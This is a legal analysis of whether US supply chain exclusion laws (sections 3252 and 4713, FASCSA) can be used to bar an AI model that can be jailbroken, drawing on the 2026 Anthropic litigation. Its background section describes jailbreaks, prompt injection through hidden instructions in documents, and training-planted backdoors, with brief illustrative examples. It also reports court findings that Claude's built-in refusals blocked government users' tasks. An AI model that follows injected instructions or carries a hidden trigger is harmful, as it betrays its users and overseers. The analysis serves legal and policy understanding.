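# Whether US supply chain exclusion laws can be used against an AI model because it can be jailbroken

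## Background: excluding suppliers, and how AI models are subverted

US federal agencies can exclude a supplier or product from their purchases on security grounds, even when the supplier has broken no law or contract. The main statutes allow this for "supply chain risk", which is roughly the danger that someone will tamper with a product to spy on, disrupt or manipulate the systems that depend on it. Congress wrote these exclusion authorities between about 2010 and 2018, before agencies were buying large language models. A person can subvert such a model with text alone, which is mostly not true of ordinary software. Could an agency exclude a model because users can "jailbreak" it, getting it to do what its safeguards exist to prevent? And can the government use the same laws against a developer that limits what customers may do with its model?

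The second question has reached the courts. Early in 2026 the Defense Department (now also called the Department of War) excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after the company refused to drop contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. A federal trial court ruled against the department in August under one statute, and a federal appeals court ruled for it in September under another.

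No agency is known to have excluded a model for being easy to jailbreak, so answering the question means applying existing statutes to facts that no court has yet considered. The closest statement on record is in the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, as writing there that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation", but he went on to describe manipulation by Anthropic itself.

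Agencies already use these models for sensitive work. The Defense Department runs commercial frontier models on both classified and unclassified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). GenAI.mil, its platform for everyday unclassified work, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In October the department launched a trial of AI for managing classification and the handling of sensitive military information (DefenseScoop, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and NASA were among the civilian agencies using Anthropic's products when President Trump ordered the whole government to stop using them in February 2026.

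### How a model reaches an agency

The company that trains a model is often not the company that sells it to the government. In a typical chain, the developer trains the model, a cloud provider or reseller hosts it, a main contractor builds it into a product, and the agency uses the product. Intelligence and defense agencies, for example, began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, according to a copy of an earlier trial court decision, *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. From March 2025, the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through partner platforms. Other defense systems have different suppliers and deployment methods.

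The developer has the most control before delivery and may have almost none afterwards. It trains the model, teaches it to refuse certain requests and writes the usage policy, in which customers agree to avoid certain uses. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's part in these deployments ends once it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut down the deployed copy, or see the department's prompts. The copy does not change on its own, and an "update" means training a new model to replace it.

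Cloud providers and the department test each new Claude model before anyone uses it operationally. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. OpenAI's product also underwent security testing, which lasted months, before the department approved it for unclassified work, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. The government also vets the company and the hosting. The department granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest levels of federal cloud security certification for unclassified information. These approvals mostly concern the firm and its computing environment, so they are weak evidence of how well a model resists hostile text.

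Further down the supply chain, the main contractor and the agency make the choices that probably matter most for security. They decide which databases the model can search, whether it can send messages or run programs, which employees may use it, and what it may do without a person's approval.

A developer keeps more control over a model under an ordinary commercial subscription. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and the monitor cannot affect the model's behavior. One can infer, though no court has addressed the point, that a jailbreak of the public product is a poor guide to how the agency's copy would behave, because that copy may have fewer restrictions to get around and may lack the filter that would have stopped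 the attempt.

### The powers

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) defines a "source" as a supplier or potential supplier, including one below the main contractor, so a developer can be a source without ever having signed a contract with the government. A "covered article" is the information technology that the Act protects, including software and cloud services. The Act created two powers. Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) lets an agency head exclude a source from that agency's own purchases. Another section, titled *Functions and authorities*, authorizes FASCSA orders, which can bind many agencies at once. The Defense Department has an older power of its own under section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252).

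| Power | Who acts | How far the effect reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Section 4713 | The head of an executive agency | That agency's purchases of covered articles, including subcontracts |
| FASCSA order | The Secretary of Homeland Security (civilian agencies), the Secretary of Defense (defense and most national security systems) or the Director of National Intelligence (intelligence agencies), after an interagency council's recommendation | Every agency the order names and its contractors' federal work; the whole government if all three officials act together. An order can also require agencies to remove products they already have |
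| Section 3252 | The Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | Defense purchases for national security systems, including subcontracts |
| Ban naming a company in statute | Congress | As far as Congress chooses, which can include contractors' own use of a product |
| Cybersecurity directive | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Civilian agencies' information systems, including those that contractors run for them; national security systems are outside it |
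| Ordinary freedom not to buy | The agency and its contracting officers | The purchase or contract in question |

The council that recommends FASCSA orders has members from the budget office, the government's central purchasing agency, the intelligence director's office and the Departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce. The U.S. Congress set this membership in the *Strengthening and Enhancing Cyber-capabilities by Utilizing Risk Exposure Technology Act* (2019 compilation). An agency head acting under section 4713 does not need the council. The agency's own chief acquisition officer and chief information officer make the recommendation, so the power is quicker to use and stays inside one agency.

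Section 4713 applies only to a "covered procurement", which generally means one where supply chain risk is already part of the specification, the scoring, the contract terms or the check on whether the bidder is responsible. In such a purchase, the agency can reject a source for failing a qualification requirement or scoring too low, find that it is not a responsible supplier, or tell a contractor not to use it as a subcontractor. The power expires at the end of 2033.

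Section 3252 is narrower because it applies only to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work, for the command of forces or as part of a weapon. A chatbot that helps defense staff draft routine memos on an unclassified network would probably be covered by section 4713 but not by section 3252. Both sections would cover a model that sorts intelligence reports.

Of the powers that do not need a new law, a FASCSA order has the most practical effect on other contractors. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the standard contract clause requires contractors to check a government website for new orders at least every three months. If they find that they supplied or used a prohibited product, they must report it within three business days. Subcontractors at every tier have the same duties, though a contractor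 can ask for a waiver. Neither a FASCSA order nor section 3252 stops a contractor from using the product in business unrelated to its government work.

The labels are easy to mix up, and practitioners have done so. In March 2026 the Defense Department sent Anthropic two notices, one under section 3252 and one under FASCSA. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) discussed the second under the heading of a FASCSA order. The appeals court treated it as an action under section 4713, which fits, since the notice covered only the department's purchases.

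The option in the last row of the table requires no finding of risk. In the Anthropic litigation, nobody disputed that the department could choose another vendor. An agency can also end a contract "for convenience", without alleging fault, if it pays the supplier's costs and a reasonable profit on the work done. Either way, other contractors can keep using the supplier. (Debarment, the usual penalty for misconduct, is different. It typically lasts up to three years, applies across all agencies and requires grounds such as fraud or serious failure to perform.) An agency that only wants a model that is harder to jailbreak can therefore often get one without any exclusion authority. The statutes matter when the government wants the exclusion to extend to subcontractors, existing systems or other agencies.

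### Jailbreaks, prompt injections, backdoors and refusals

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and nothing inside it reliably separates the two. Its safeguards come mostly from training, which makes good behavior more likely but does not guarantee it, and developers sometimes add filters. Four different problems can result, and a court could well treat them differently because they differ in who acts, when, and whether the buyer knows.

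A jailbreak is an input from a model's user that makes the model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a school might provide an AI homework tutor that is meant to give hints but not full answers, and a pupil might get it to write a whole essay. The person responsible for a jailbreak is someone with permission to use the system, which inside an agency means an employee or a contractor.

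In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. For example, a manager might ask an assistant to summarize forty job applications, and the assistant might favor one applicant because of instructions hidden in that application. The attacker doesn't need an account, only a way to get a document in front of the model, and agencies regularly read documents from strangers. This report uses "jailbreak susceptibility" to mean how easily jailbreaks or prompt injections subvert a model, although an agency has reason to worry about the two to different degrees.

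A backdoor planted in training is a hidden behavior that someone put into the model before delivery and that appears only in response to a particular cue. For example, a shop's translation tool might work accurately for months, except that it always turns complaints about one brand into praise. The developer, a rogue employee or an outsider who corrupted the training data could have planted the behavior. Testers may miss it unless they happen to try the cue. "Backdoor" can also mean a secret way to reach into a system after delivery, and the Anthropic dispute involved both meanings. The trial court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no such access. That finding does not by itself rule out a behavior planted before delivery, but the court also noted that nothing in the government's record explained how any backdoor would work, or why testing before deployment would fail to reveal hidden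 biases.

A model that refuses a request, such as one to forge a doctor's note, is working as its developer intended, but the refusal can still cause minor or serious problems for an agency. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, and the trial court saw no sign that the agency thought the limits were malicious or even negligent. The D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), gave more weight to the fact that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Those restrictions are part of the copy the government receives, regardless of what access the developer has afterwards.

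A refusal also differs from a usage restriction, which is a contract term or policy that forbids certain uses. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans was a usage restriction, and the trial court found that the company had no technical means of enforcing it in the department's systems. A customer could breach it without jailbreaking the model. Refusals are harder to distinguish from backdoors. The distinction depends on disclosure, because a refusal that the developer kept secret would look much like a backdoor to the agency that encountered it. The government told the trial court that it feared Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model".

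An agency that insists on a model without the developer's restrictions has less reason to object that users can get around them. A jailbreak defeats a safeguard, so if a model has no refusals, users can only jailbreak the limits that the agency itself has set. The agency could still object to prompt injection, because a model that will do anything lawful for its user may also follow instructions that an outsider has placed in the material it reads.

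### Two kinds of harm

A subverted model can damage the agency that runs it, for example by leaking records, leaving a warning out of a summary or taking an action nobody authorized. The damage depends heavily on what the agency has connected the model to. One US official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and could not work inside an email inbox. The official loses hours of productivity as a result, but a hostile email cannot reach the model directly, and a misled model can do less. The same model would be a much larger risk in an inbox with permission to send replies, even though the developer would have changed nothing.

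The other harm falls mostly on the public. Someone outside government jailbreaks a model that anyone can subscribe to and uses it to commit fraud or write malicious software. This need not involve any agency system. Exclusion authorities apply to federal purchases and federal systems, so excluding the developer would not affect that person's subscription. The case is harder to classify if an outsider uses a jailbroken public model to break into an agency's network, because the agency is then a victim. But the agency would be just as much a victim if it had never bought the model.

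## What the statutes mean by supply chain risk

Section 3252 and section 4713 both let officials exclude a supplier because of "supply chain risk", but Congress gave the phrase a different definition in each. Both definitions are a single long sentence about something a person might do to a product or system. Taken apart, the two sentences in the U.S. Code look like this:

| Element | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
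|---|---|---|
| Who might act | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | Design, integrity, manufacturing, production, distribution, installation, operation or maintenance | All of these, plus disposition and retirement |
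| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | A national security system | Covered articles, and the information stored or transmitted on them |

FASCSA orders also use the section 4713 definition, by cross-reference. The intelligence agencies have a parallel statute, and its definition in the U.S. Code matches the one in section 3252 word for word.

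Congress probably meant the two definitions to differ. It first enacted the older law in the defense authorization act for 2011 and wrote it into Title 10 of the U.S. Code in August 2018. FASCSA, with "any person", followed in December of the same year. The drafters had the older sentence to copy, and they changed it in about half a dozen places. When Congress rewrote the procedures in section 3252 in December 2024, it left the wording of the definition alone. (It did move the definition from subsection (e) to subsection (d), so older commentary cites it under a different letter.)

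### The elements

Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The closest official explanation is in the Defense Department's 2012 instructions, which, as the Northern District of California noted, described the danger as "sabotage or subversion" by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". "Other hostile elements" could include an American, such as an engineer who takes a bribe, but the person still has to be hostile. The phrase "any person" has no such requirement and, because "person" ordinarily includes companies in federal statutes, covers the developer, a reseller, a thief and the agency's own staff.

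Both definitions require that the risk come from a person. If a model misreads dates because its training left it bad at them, an agency might sensibly refuse to buy it, but no person has interfered with anything. Both definitions also cover what someone "may" do, so officials don't have to wait for an attack or prove that one has happened.

The acts listed in section 3252 are all hostile. Section 4713 adds "extract data", which could describe theft or a routine backup, and ends with "manipulate", which could also be hostile or innocent. Lawyers have two standard arguments about such a list. A general word after "otherwise" is usually read in light of the specific words before it, so "otherwise manipulate" would mean something like sabotage. But "maliciously" modifies only one verb in the list, and Congress would have had little reason to include it if every listed act already had to be malicious.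 The D.C. Circuit majority held that the verbs require no bad motive, while the dissenting judge would have required deception, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.

The list of what a person might interfere with consists mostly of stages in a product's life, from design to maintenance. Section 4713 adds disposal, which matters when a retired system still holds an agency's records. The list also includes "integrity", which is a property of the product, not a stage. "Operation" is the most important word for software because it extends both definitions to the period after delivery, when the agency is using the product.

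The words "so as to" connect the act with its effect, and they can express either a purpose or a result. The difference matters if, for example, an intruder secretly uses an agency's server to mine cryptocurrency and disrupts the system by slowing it down, without meaning to. If "so as to" means "in order to", neither definition covers this case. If it means "with the result that", section 4713 covers it and section 3252 might. Ordinary usage favors purpose. Even that reading would not limit section 4713 to malicious actors, because a developer can deliberately block a use for decent reasons.

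The effects listed in the two statutes differ more than they first appear to. Suppose someone alters a mapping program so that it runs as fast as ever but steers convoys past a particular town. That person has certainly manipulated the program's function, as section 4713 puts it. Whether the function has been "degraded", the word used in section 3252, is arguable, though the department would have a good case. Or suppose a contractor's employee copies personnel files and nothing stops working. Section 4713 easily covers this because it mentions both "extract data" and stored information, while under section 3252 the government would have to show that the theft falls under "surveil".

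An oddity in the wording of section 4713 also makes it easier to satisfy. The definition uses "manipulate" and "operation" twice, first to describe the act and then to describe its effect. A person could therefore meet the definition by manipulating a product's operation so as to manipulate its operation, and a single event could be both act and effect. Under section 3252, the government has to show a risk both that someone will subvert the system and that doing so will harm the system.

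### Models as covered articles, developers as sources

The term "covered article" includes both cloud services and software, so an AI model is covered whether a cloud company hosts it or the agency installs a copy on its own machines. The term also includes products with embedded information technology, such as a drone with a model inside, and the processing of controlled unclassified information (sensitive but unclassified material that government rules protect) on a contractor's computers. The D.C. Circuit could not have upheld the exclusion of Claude under section 4713 unless Claude was a covered article.

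Section 3252 protects national security systems. It treats an AI model as a "covered item of supply" only if the Defense Department buys it for inclusion in such a system and the model's "loss of integrity" could put the system at risk. According to the definition that FindLaw reproduces, national security systems include intelligence, command and weapons systems, as well as any system that is always subject to the procedures for protecting classified information. That would cover the commercial models that the department runs on classified networks. Payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software is generally excluded.

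A developer with no government contract can still be a "source" because the FASCSA regulations apply the term to suppliers "of products or services, at any tier". Neither section 4713 nor section 3252 has its own definition of the term.

A company can be a source and still be outside the reach of an exclusion. For subcontracts, section 4713 lets an agency refuse consent to one with a source, or tell the main contractor not to consider the source. An ordinary Claude license taken out by a contractor's programmers may not count as a subcontract. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the trial court that the government's section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a specific effort. On that reading, a contractor could still use Claude under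 a general license to write software for a national security system. That position concerned one designation, and no court has ruled on the same question under section 4713. But the two statutes describe the subcontract power in nearly the same words, so a vendor could fairly hold the government to the same position under section 4713.

FASCSA orders are more flexible because the regulations allow an exclusion order to name a covered article as well as a source, whereas every action on the section 4713 list is against a source. An official worried about one version of one model could in principle use a FASCSA order to exclude that version and leave the developer's other products alone.

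### What officials may weigh

Section 4713 does not list what makes a supplier risky. The interagency council that recommends FASCSA orders included such a list in its 2020 interim rule, under the heading "supply chain risk information". FindLaw's copy has fourteen entries. Some are about the supplier, including its ability to deliver as expected and any foreign control over it. Several are about the agency's own situation: the environment where the product is used, the harm if someone compromised it, the alternatives on the market, and the capacity to mitigate the risk. The list ends with a catch-all for anything else relevant to the security, quality or trustworthiness of products and suppliers, and a summary of all the above.

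This list includes product vulnerabilities, though mostly under other names. Officials may consider the "security, authenticity, and integrity of covered articles", the "exploitability of a system", and what data and system privileges a product has. The word "vulnerability" appears in an entry about federal systems, programs and facilities, and again in the summary, which rates threat and vulnerability each from 1 to 5. Security specialists usually use "threat" to mean somebody who might attack and "vulnerability" to mean a weakness the attacker could use. A badly secured product that nobody has reason to attack might score 5 for vulnerability and 1 for threat, and the rule has no formula for combining the two scores.

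So an agency can consider a product's weaknesses, but that does not mean a weakness alone is enough. The entries describe information worth collecting, while the rule defines supply chain risk separately, repeating the statute almost word for word, including the phrase "any person". A weakness is best understood as evidence of how likely someone is to succeed in manipulating the product. The council also could not have widened the statute by regulation.

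The Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) replaced the interim rule with a final one in August 2021. Wiley's *FASC Issues Final Rule on Securing Information and Communications Technology Supply Chains* (2021) describes the changes as minor modifications and clarifications. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Regulations*, includes a section on evaluating sources and covered articles, as well as rules for exclusion and removal orders. The council wrote these rules for its own work, but they indirectly affect an agency acting alone under section 4713, because its officers must review any risk assessment that the council's information-sharing agency has made available.

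The Defense Department's procurement rules give officials much less guidance. They repeat the section 3252 definition, and in a standard notice to bidders, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), the department warns that it may consider "information, public and non-public", without specifying what that information should show. The rules come closest to addressing product security with the phrase "loss of integrity", which helps define which components are covered. Whether a model is a covered item depends on whether its failure could harm the wider system. If it is covered, the department would still need to find a risk that an adversary will subvert the system.

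### Vulnerability, foreign ownership and responsibility

Federal cybersecurity law defines a security vulnerability, roughly, as any attribute of hardware, software or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. A vulnerability exists whether or not anyone intends to use it, while a supply chain risk concerns conduct, specifically the possibility that someone will interfere with a product. The two often overlap, because a person who wants to interfere with a product will look for vulnerabilities, and a person who has already done so may have left some behind.

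FASCSA is the second title of a larger 2018 law, the *SECURE Technology Act*. In the first title, Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to set a policy for people who report "security vulnerabilities" in the department's information systems, and set up a trial of bug bounties, which are payments for finding such flaws. In the second title, Congress defined supply chain risk without using the word "vulnerability". A vendor could argue from this that Congress saw flaws as things to find and fix, and saw supply chain risk as something else. The argument has limited force, because the first title concerns one department's own systems and Congress had no particular reason to define the risks of buying products in the same terms.

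Section 4713 expressly bars an agency from excluding an otherwise qualified source "based solely on the fact of foreign ownership". Ownership can still be evidence of supply chain risk. The council's list includes a supplier's ties to foreign entities and the legal regime of any country where it operates, since a foreign government may be able to order a company to tamper with its products. Section 3252 has no matching rule, but its use of the word "adversary" has some of the same effect, because a friendly foreign owner is not an adversary.

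There is no equivalent rule against excluding a source based solely on a vulnerability. The government could argue that Congress knew how to rule out a ground for exclusion and did not rule out this one. The vendor would answer that Congress had no need to, because the definition never covered a flaw without a person to exploit it. The omission is consistent with both views, so it should not give either side much support.

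The third related concept is a finding that a contractor is not "responsible". Before making an award, a contracting officer has to decide whether the bidder has the money, skill, record and honesty to do the work. A company that habitually ignores reports of security flaws might fail that test on its record alone, even if no saboteur is involved and neither definition of supply chain risk applies. Section 4713 connects the two ideas by letting an agency find a source not responsible "based on considerations of supply chain risk". The list of actions in section 3252, as it appears in the U.S. Code, does not include that option.

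### An unpatched flaw

An ordinary software flaw is a good test of these definitions. Suppose an agency uses a document viewer, and a researcher discovers that a specially made file can make the viewer run an attacker's code. The flaw is a programmer's honest mistake. The developer learns of it in March and has not released a fix by June.

The developer has not sabotaged anything, and carelessness does not count as subversion, so any supply chain risk must come from people who might use the flaw. A foreign intelligence service could send a file that exploits it to someone working on a national security system, subverting the system's operation in order to spy on it. That satisfies the literal wording of section 3252. Section 4713 is easier to satisfy because any criminal who used the flaw would qualify.

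This reading is too broad because nearly all software of any size has exploitable flaws. Nearly everything an agency buys would carry a supply chain risk, so other parts of the statutes would have to limit what agencies can exclude. Before an ordinary section 4713 exclusion, the agency's officers must find that the risk is "significant". (Section 3252 contained the same word until the 2024 amendment removed it.) Both statutes also require a finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. For a document viewer, installing a patch or blocking the file type is an obvious measure to consider.

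A lawyer for the developer would start from the phrase "supply chain". Most of the stages in the definitions are things that suppliers do, so the lawyer would argue that the interference must come from someone involved in making, delivering or maintaining the product. On this view, an outsider who exploits an honest mistake in a finished product is an ordinary security problem. The word "operation" weakens this argument, because agencies usually operate what they buy. But suppliers also operate products when they run them as cloud services, so the word could still refer to something suppliers do. The phrase "any person" is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it isn't limited to suppliers.

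No court is known to have decided between these readings for an ordinary flaw. For section 3252, the developer's reading seems clearly better, because the statute's verbs all describe hostile acts and the 2012 instructions support that reading. Section 4713 is a closer call, and more of its text supports the government's reading.

Both definitions would clearly apply if a hostile government had paid the programmer to plant the flaw, or if its agents had broken into the developer's update server and hidden malicious code in the fix. It is less clear whether they would apply to a developer that has a fix ready but withholds it until the agency pays for an upgrade. Section 3252 probably would not cover a pricing dispute. Under section 4713, though, an agency could argue that the developer was manipulating the product's maintenance to deny its use, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the developer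 could not defend itself by showing that it only wanted to be paid.

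## The exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings on what the statutes cover

The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which began over a contract term, gave judges their first known opportunity to apply these definitions to an AI developer.

### From a contract term to two designations

In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, during discussions about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department told the company to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. By January 2026 Anthropic's policy for defense customers was looser than its commercial policy and allowed, for example, foreign intelligence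 analysis and offensive cyber operations.

Anthropic's objections were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences a mistake might have. The company also believed that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, could collect more information about Americans than the user intended. Amodei offered several times to help the department move to another vendor.

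Two episodes from these months later became part of the government's case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. In the second episode, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive operation abroad, and press reports in the court record linked the company's concerns to the January 3 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the executive's question as a sign that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and nobody disputes that Amodei told the department, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection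 to the use.

On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He did not suggest that the models were insecure or open to compromise. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on February 26.

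The next afternoon President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Defense Department and some others would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that, effective immediately, no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

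The formal documents came afterwards. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation is dated March 2. Hegseth's two determinations, under sections 3252 and 4713, are dated March 3, and Anthropic received the notices on March 4. Within days, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove the company's products. Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9. It had to file in two courts because Congress requires challenges to section 4713 exclusions to go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

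### The Michael memorandum

The government's written reasons for the section 3252 designation fill four pages. Michael said that AI models "are acutely vulnerable to manipulation" while warning that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during combat operations. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The passages that the Northern District of California quoted all concern what Anthropic might do, rather than what a user might do with a clever prompt or an outsider might do by hiding instructions in a document.

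Michael also described how the risk had grown. He wrote that it started as "a potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" and rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law. It rose again when, by his account, the company asked for an approval role in operational decisions, then when it became "increasingly hostile" through the press, and then when its leadership questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

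None of these four steps is a technical finding about the model. Michael described Claude's technical properties as a manageable problem and said the company's conduct made the risk unacceptable. The memorandum therefore offers little support to an official who wants to exclude a model for a technical weakness.

The memorandum's legal theory was that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave it "an operational veto" over the department, and that seeking such a veto was enough to meet the statutory definition of supply chain risk.

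### Judge Lin's ruling under section 3252

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California rejected that theory on August 27. She granted Anthropic summary judgment, deciding the issue without a trial because the material facts were not in dispute. Lin held that the text of section 3252 is "directed at covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and argued for them over months of emails, so its bargaining position was unrelated to the conduct Congress was addressing.

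The government also had a stronger argument, because the definition lets officials act on a prediction. Its lawyers argued that even if bargaining is not subversion, a company this hostile might turn to sabotage if it could not get its way. Lin answered that the record did not support this prediction. It showed that Anthropic had openly insisted on two terms, and that one employee had asked a question and then done nothing. She found no explanation of why these facts led the department to fear that Anthropic would "poison" its own models.

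Michael's memorandum relied on the idea that Anthropic could reach into a deployed model, but by then the government had backed away from that claim and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. Lin observed that many companies selling information technology to the military could slip an unwanted function into an update if they wished. Anthropic differed in that it had asked questions and publicly explained why it refused the department's terms, and she held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or bargaining stubbornly. Even "maximum deference" to the department's expertise did not change the result, because officials had given no basis for expecting covert sabotage.

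Her ruling does not depend on Anthropic's lack of access. She wrote that the declaration describing how Claude is deployed added clarity but was not necessary to her conclusion. This suggests that being able to change a deployed model, for example by hosting it, would not by itself make a developer an "adversary" under section 3252. The department would still need some evidence that the developer, or someone else, was hostile.

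The concession about "black box" models is less useful to other vendors. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than its competitors, not that any of them is safe. It would have no reason to concede the same about a model with an unusual and well-documented weakness.

Lin also ruled on Hegseth's order that military contractors stop all business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorized the order. She noted that section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a company from serving other agencies. Because she also ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process and the required findings, an appeals court could uphold her judgment without deciding what section 3252 means by supply chain risk. Her interpretation does not bind other judges because it comes from a trial court, though they may find it persuasive.

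### The D.C. Circuit's ruling under section 4713

In the section 4713 case, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government".

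If unpredictability were enough, an agency could exclude any large language model. But remarks at a hearing have no legal force, and Katsas, joined by Rao, based the September 25 decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (No. 26-1049) on the more specific ground of what Anthropic does to its own product.

The majority's interpretation depends on the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". Anthropic argued that the definition should require ill intent because Congress wrote it with hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority disagreed, and took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA, which had joined a brief supporting Anthropic. With those meanings, the definition covers a risk that any person, for any reason, will control how a product works so as to withhold some use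 of it. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The facts fitted this reading of the statute easily. Anthropic told the court that it builds restrictions into Claude. For example, it blocks the model from helping to make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority relied on occasions when these restrictions had blocked government users, and on the dispute over the overseas operation, which had left the department unsure whether the model would "perform as needed and intended", in the D.C. Circuit's words. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations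 to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Anthropic's main factual defense was that it has no "kill switch" or other way into a deployed model. Lin had found the same, and the majority did not need to contradict her because its concern was the next version of Claude. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and Bot Mutiny quotes the majority as writing that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Refusing every update would leave the department with an aging model while its rivals' models improved.

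Anthropic could reply that the department and its cloud providers test each new version and can reject one that refuses too much. The government's best answer is that a test covers only the tasks testers think to try, and a commander may need something nobody tried. Both arguments have some merit. The majority also said that judges owe "more deference" to the department on national security assessments, and it held that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. That holding is weaker than a finding by the court that Claude is dangerous.

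The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252, which it considered to define supply chain risk more narrowly than section 4713. The rulings are therefore compatible as interpretations of the two statutes. A developer that openly limits its product can be a supply chain risk under section 4713 without being one under section 3252. The courts disagree more sharply about the government's motives, since Lin found unlawful retaliation for protected speech and the D.C. Circuit found none.

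The D.C. Circuit's holding leaves unclear whether a vendor can be excluded for its contract terms alone. The majority relied both on restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude and on the two bans in its contract terms. Training changes a product's design, so it can at least be described as manipulating the product, but a contract term leaves the product unchanged, and Anthropic could not enforce its bans technically. A vendor that restricts use only by contract could fairly argue that the decision does not cover its case. The department would point to the word "risk" and argue that a vendor with strong views about how its product is used may train those views into the next version.

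The case also did not involve manipulation by anyone outside the company. The phrase "any person" is broad enough to include users and attackers, and the majority refused to require a bad motive, which would apply to them as easily as to a developer. But that is an inference from the majority's reasoning, and whether the reasoning extends to jailbreaks is still an open question.

### The dissent and the legislative history

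Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic on the meaning of "manipulate", which she read narrowly in light of the hostile verbs listed before it. On her reading, the definition covers "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", but not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

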